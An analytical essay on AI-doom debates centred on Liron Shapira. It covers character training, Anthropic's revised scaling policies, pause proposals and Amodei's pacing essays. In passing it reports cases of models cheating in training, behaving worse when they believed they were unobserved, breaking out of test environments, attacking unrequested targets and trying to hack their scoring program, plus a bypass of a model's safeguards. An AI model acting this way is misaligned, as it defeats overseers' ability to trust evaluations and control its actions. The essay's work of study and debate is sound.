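The goal engine argument is weakest where it assumes that planning ability and character separate in real models. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, offered some evidence that a model can have the ability without the character. Introducing the Roon debate, he said that models trained purely to be helpful, without safety measures, are "often shockingly amoral". He was thinking of an early version of GPT-4 that he had used. But he also said that AI's ability to understand human values and act ethically had far exceeded his expectations.

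Anthropic's experiments suggest a more complicated relationship. In one that Amodei describes, researchers told Claude not to cheat and then trained it in real production environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments, which let Claude cheat and still think of itself as good.

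Learning to cheat changed the driver, whereas if Shapira's picture were literally correct, it should have changed only the engine. The result is hardly reassuring, though, because a single instruction determined whether the character was good or bad.

Amodei also reports that training a model at the level of character is surprisingly powerful and carries over well to new situations. He gives no figures and admits that nobody can be sure this will hold. Companies can't rely on testing to find out, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests, and when researchers altered a model's internal beliefs so that it thought it wasn't being evaluated, its behaviour got worse.

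Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more confident than Amodei that an AI's character will stay in control. According to the notes to Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), he takes the success so far of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as evidence that AI will probably remain compliant. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Shapira later paraphrased this kind of reply as the claim that a friendly personality will always be there to discard the harmful plans.

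Shapira suspected that Adelstein's 2.6% was an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Adelstein multiplied the probabilities of several steps, which gives too low an answer if the later probabilities don't allow for the earlier steps having happened. For example, five steps at 50% each come to about 3%, but if each of the last four is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is about 20%.

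Shapira answers that a good driver in one car doesn't stop other people from copying the engine. Optimists can reply that friendly AIs would protect us from unfriendly ones, but on this point Amodei is closer to Shapira. Amodei warns that companies share training methods, so their AIs may all fail in the same way, and that even a few misaligned AIs might exploit technologies that favour attack over defence.

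The most direct reply to the goal engine argument came from Quintin Pope in October 2023, when he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. In 2026, Shapira reissued their debate in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope said that even if AI became the powerful planner Shapira imagines, its training data would determine what it used its planning for, as it does for humans. He added that a model that generalises better will also generalise better from the feedback that teaches it to behave.

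Shapira answered that feedback works only while people can judge what they are rating. He imagined a future model that asks people to approve a DNA sequence. The sequence looks harmless, so they approve it, and two days later everybody dies. Pope doubted that a model could get that good at bioengineering without data humans could at least partly interpret, because he thought reasoning alone couldn't take it far beyond its training.

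Shapira replied that someone watching fish swim and beavers build dams a million years ago wouldn't have expected any species to reach the Moon. Pope said that humans did so because they pass knowledge down the generations, whereas most of what a beaver learns is lost when it dies. Pope saw no reason to expect AI to make a similar leap.

Pope's doubts about reasoning look weaker now. By 22 May 2026, Shapira was discussing OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Pope's point about what an AI uses its planning for still holds, because it doesn't depend on how good the planning gets.

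Roon, who put the chance of extinction below 1%, also thought that models absorb much of human character from the internet. He had seen them apply it sensibly in situations far from anything in their training. But he called it obvious that enough optimisation pressure on a task, without guardrails, will probably misalign a model. His optimism therefore depends partly on how much of that pressure companies apply.

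Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the Astera Institute and puts P(doom) at 90%, thinks an AI can become competent either by imitating people or by learning what gets results, and that today's models owe most of their ability to imitation. In his account, companies have so far added only a little reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task and a program checks the result, such as the answer to a maths problem.

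Byrnes told Shapira about a paper that found that models trained this way rarely produce an answer the original model wouldn't have found in a thousand attempts. Picking one answer from a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Byrnes credited the initial training with hundreds or thousands of bits. He also warned that researchers outside the big companies may not know those companies' latest methods.

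If Byrnes is right, today's models get both their abilities and their humanlike character mostly from imitating people, so they don't contain a separate, powerful ability that could be redirected to new goals. For now, that supports Amodei's case. But Byrnes doesn't think imitation can produce a real country of geniuses, which would have to invent whole fields that no human has written about. It would have to keep learning from what works, and he expects this to dilute the niceness it had copied from people. He takes hope from the fact that human brains also learn from results without making everyone ruthless, and he is trying to find out how.

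The Erdős disproof is hard to reconcile with this account. Either imitation can produce more new ideas than Byrnes thought, or companies already use more of the training he fears.

### How Claude Code changed Shapira's mind

In the same interview, Shapira admitted that he had been wrong about how hard it would be to build agents that do a task and then stop and wait for the next command. He had been using Claude Code in earnest for a couple of weeks and found this "easier than I thought". He had believed that even a request for a cup of coffee might lead a capable AI to optimise the universe, but he was losing that belief. He called the change slight but significant. His most likely scenario now included a few golden years in which geniuses in a data centre happily take orders, and he said Amodei might be correct about that.

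He still expects disaster afterwards, and explained why with an analogy to flight. An aeroplane needs air to push against, and today's AI similarly needs human examples. A rocket can go anywhere because it doesn't need air, and he expects a later kind of AI not to need human examples. This analogy lets him dismiss almost any good news, because however well a model behaves, he can say that it still depends on human examples.

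The change has barely affected his P(doom). In the 2023 debate with Pope, Shapira put it at about 50% by 2040, and in the notes to the reissue he wrote that Pope had "forced me to update my position". Claude Code then gave him a second reason for hope, but by June 2026 he had changed only the deadline in his estimate. The abilities of current models have surprised him too, so faster progress may have offset much of the good news, but he hasn't explained how he weighed the two.

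## His view of company safety plans and the case for a pause

Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI's good character will last, so much depends on whether the company building it would stop in time. The companies' main answer is the responsible scaling policy, a written commitment to add safeguards or hold back when their models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

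Shapira has said little about scaling policies by name. They don't come up in his episode on Amodei's essay, and in June 2026 he said policy was "really not even my wheelhouse". But he does demand that companies draw a danger line before they reach it, which is what a scaling policy is meant to do.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

The company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and sets out the safeguards that a model with that capability would need. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the safeguards for this risk, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and protections against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026), announcing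 a later version of the policy, said it had taken such precautions even when it wasn't sure a model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready, according to a line quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

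Anthropic's safety plan always had an exception in a footnote. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to say it might lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its safety plan, effective 24 February 2026. The plan now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it now only recommends protecting more dangerous models from theft by the most capable states, which it had previously promised to do.

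Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model that could largely automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. In any other case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The policy therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation lab leaders keep describing.

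Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for automated research. Until February, one threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

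Under the July text, a model crosses the higher line if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count a doubling in the pace of AI progress if automated research was plausibly a large part of the cause. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain, doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. Anthropic would not count AI tools that greatly sped up research if other factors slowed it down by as much. This exclusion fits the company's aim of detecting runaway progress, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the work of improving AI without triggering this part of the test.

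### The demand for goalposts

In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that much more significant action might eventually be warranted, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than there was at the time. Shapira replied that the essay should have listed what evidence Amodei would need to see. Harlan Stewart was unsure what could count as such evidence, since models had already broken into parts of their test environments to complete a task. He also argued that because stopping would cost AI lab leaders immense wealth, they should commit to a threshold before they have a reason to rationalize crossing it.

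Shapira cited Altman as an example of a leader who did name a condition for slowing down. According to Shapira, Altman once said it might be time to slow down when new models' capabilities began to surprise their makers, but a year or two later he was saying he loved training the next GPT because it was a fun puzzle to see what new capabilities came out.

Shapira gave both remarks from memory, without dates. The second resembles one Altman made to the Financial Times in November 2023, when he called predicting the next model's abilities a "fun guessing game". Altman added that OpenAI was trying to get better at predicting them because it mattered for safety, which Shapira leaves out. Even in Shapira's wording, Altman's first remark was only that it "might be time" to slow down. Altman seems to have dismissed a warning sign he once took seriously, which is bad enough, but this doesn't show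 that he broke a promise.

Shapira had said that companies easily exceed goalposts and then redefine them. When the episode came out on 4 February 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, had its goalposts in writing, and its policy still contained both the research threshold and the promise to hold back. Neither Shapira nor Stewart mentioned this, which was a serious omission. Twenty days later, however, Anthropic gave Shapira a better example of the pattern he described than anything in the episode. It removed the threshold just as it was losing the ability to show whether its models had crossed it, though it never said they had.

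### The defence of scaling policies

Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder who headed its training work, championed the policy early on. In 2024 he said that people judging whether a company would follow through should also look at its governance and track record, which for Anthropic now includes the February revision.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset at losing a policy that had felt like Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast". But he pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy to him as conditional on what other companies did, and called the change massive. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*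 that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it decided to go ahead. The reports also cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also make the most telling criticism, that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework" and that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would cause far less alarm than a pause.

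Anthropic's experience also shows that goalposts are harder to set than Shapira suggests. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, there are more powerful models to test. These difficulties are a good reason to act before the evidence is clear rather than wait for "stronger evidence".

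### Is the safety work hollow?

Shapira thinks much of the work behind these policies is for show. He titled his short February 2026 essay "The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble". He described OpenAI's safety effort as fake, clueless, reckless and insane in the title of his December 2024 reaction to Scott Aaronson.

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had spent much of his time at OpenAI on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that people can tell a machine wrote it. Watermarking might catch students who cheat, but it wouldn't restrain a superintelligence. Aaronson has recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, kept asking him how to define mathematically what it means for an AI to love humanity, and that he had little progress to report.

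One visiting theorist's experience is weak evidence about a whole company. The fate of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence is stronger evidence. The company disbanded it in May 2024, less than a year after setting it up, after both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That complaint about neglect doesn't establish that the research itself was fake.

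Shapira was also doubtful about Softmax, where Emmett Shear hopes AI can learn to care about people as members of a shared group, so that nobody has to control it by force. Shear's approach does address the AI's motives, but it would still have to overcome Shapira's objection to Anthropic's work on character, which is that an AI's successors may not inherit its kindness.

### Could everyone stop?

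If no single company will stop, the alternative is a pause, meaning an enforced halt to developing more capable frontier AI, usually under an international agreement. Amodei called this "fundamentally untenable" in January 2026. He argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation.

Stewart replied that raw computation is the difficulty, and that governments can control advanced AI chips because the chips are extremely hard to manufacture. He said Amodei would be right if the essential ingredient were water. Stewart also turned Amodei's remark about self-fulfilling prophecies against him, arguing that nobody will cooperate if everyone hears that cooperation is impossible.

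He wanted Amodei to engage with the draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, while leaving existing AI in use.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was open to a coordinated slowdown, but it raised a serious objection to this kind of agreement. It said that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026), that chips have many ordinary uses, and that whoever cheated might take the lead. Tracking chips is one answer to the concealment problem, because a secret training run still uses a great many chips. But inspectors would have to find the chips that companies and governments already own.

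A treaty would also have to deal with better algorithms. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it, a ninefold gain. If a treaty froze computing power but efficiency kept tripling every year, the total gain after ten years would be about 59,000-fold, the same as after five unrestricted years (3¹⁰ = 9⁵). In that case, a ten-year freeze would delay progress by only five years. The ban on research therefore matters a great deal, but it would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

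Shapira thinks even five years would be valuable, and says that alignment only has to win its race against capabilities. According to him, Altman's reply is that there is no race, because making AI more capable is the best way to learn how to align it. Shapira found this suspiciously convenient. He said that alignment and capabilities sometimes advance together, but that researchers can plainly make progress on one without the other.

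Amodei is less opposed to slowing down than his word "untenable" suggests. At Davos that January, he said he would prefer a slower timeline and that he was confident he and Hassabis could work something out if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. Hassabis also said a somewhat slower pace would be good but would need coordination. Stewart praised Hassabis for this and wished Amodei had written something similar. Both lab leaders were talking about going more slowly, though, while MIRI wants to stop.

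### The ban on Claude Fable

In June 2026 the American government used its export-control powers to ban Claude Fable, a new Anthropic model. Officials said someone had found a dangerous way around its safeguards, and Anthropic said the method was nothing special. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, a livestream recorded on 16 June, Shapira called the ban a "clown show" with bad motives and no plan for China. He welcomed it anyway, because nobody could now tell him that a government would never step in.

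The withdrawal is a precedent for a pause, but a narrow one, because the government withdrew one company's product, while a pause would have to stop companies in several countries from training better ones. The withdrawal also didn't hold the technology back for long. By 12 September, Vonk (2026) was using Fable 5.1 to help write *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Prakash Narayanan, one of the livestream's hosts, thought such haphazard action looked selective and vengeful and would make the industry distrust the government. Shapira agreed with much of this.

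Narayanan's other objection was economic. He expected companies to spend at least a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure over the next two years. He said a pause would guarantee a depression if it prevented the growth needed to repay that spending, and politicians would have to accept the depression on the basis of a vague claim of future disaster. Shapira answered that the money was already spent and that today's models could create trillions of dollars of value as people found more uses for them. He gave no figures for this, and much of the spending Narayanan described was still to come.

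Shapira wants no more upgrades to frontier capabilities "for a while", but would leave existing models running. He would pause immediately and resume once researchers had some theory of what a superintelligence would want and how it would behave over time. But he admitted that no point feels like the natural place to stop as capabilities increase. He said he would also have called for a pause three years earlier, and "then we kind of gambled and won."

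Shapira also lacks measurable criteria for pausing and resuming AI development. It is reasonable to have none for pausing, since developers who can't tell where the danger begins should stop well before it. But his condition for resuming is too vague for a treaty, because a government that signed one would want to know when it would end.

### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

Three months after the Fable ban, Amodei decided that the evidence had become strong enough to say that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises his two reasons. AI had begun helping to build the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack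 and tried to hack the program scoring them.

This counts against the idea that Amodei would never change his mind, but he named the decisive evidence only after he had seen it. His second reason is also a more serious case of what Stewart had described in February, when Amodei was still waiting.

Amodei still rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks it's possible to build AI safely. He proposed a law that would require independent testing and set a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their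 job.

Anthropic has nevertheless begun to hold back on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. This is more restraint than Shapira's account of the labs would suggest. The delay in training addresses his worries more than the pause in releases does, because a company can keep using a model that it doesn't sell. According to Anthropic's own policy, sabotage by a misaligned AI is, for now, most likely to be a danger inside AI companies, where models can influence how their successors are trained.

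Mowshowitz noted in December that OpenAI also wants to pace frontier AI development. If the labs or a government agreed in advance on a limit to model capabilities, they would have the kind of goalpost Shapira asked for, and it would bind competitors too.

Much would depend on which measure such a limit used. One possible measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better models. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words.

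A limit on perplexity would leave a large gap, though, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at getting results without improving its predictions of text. Labs that had reached the limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Steven Byrnes expects to wear away the niceness that models copy from people. The limit could therefore speed up work on the kind of AI that Shapira fears most.
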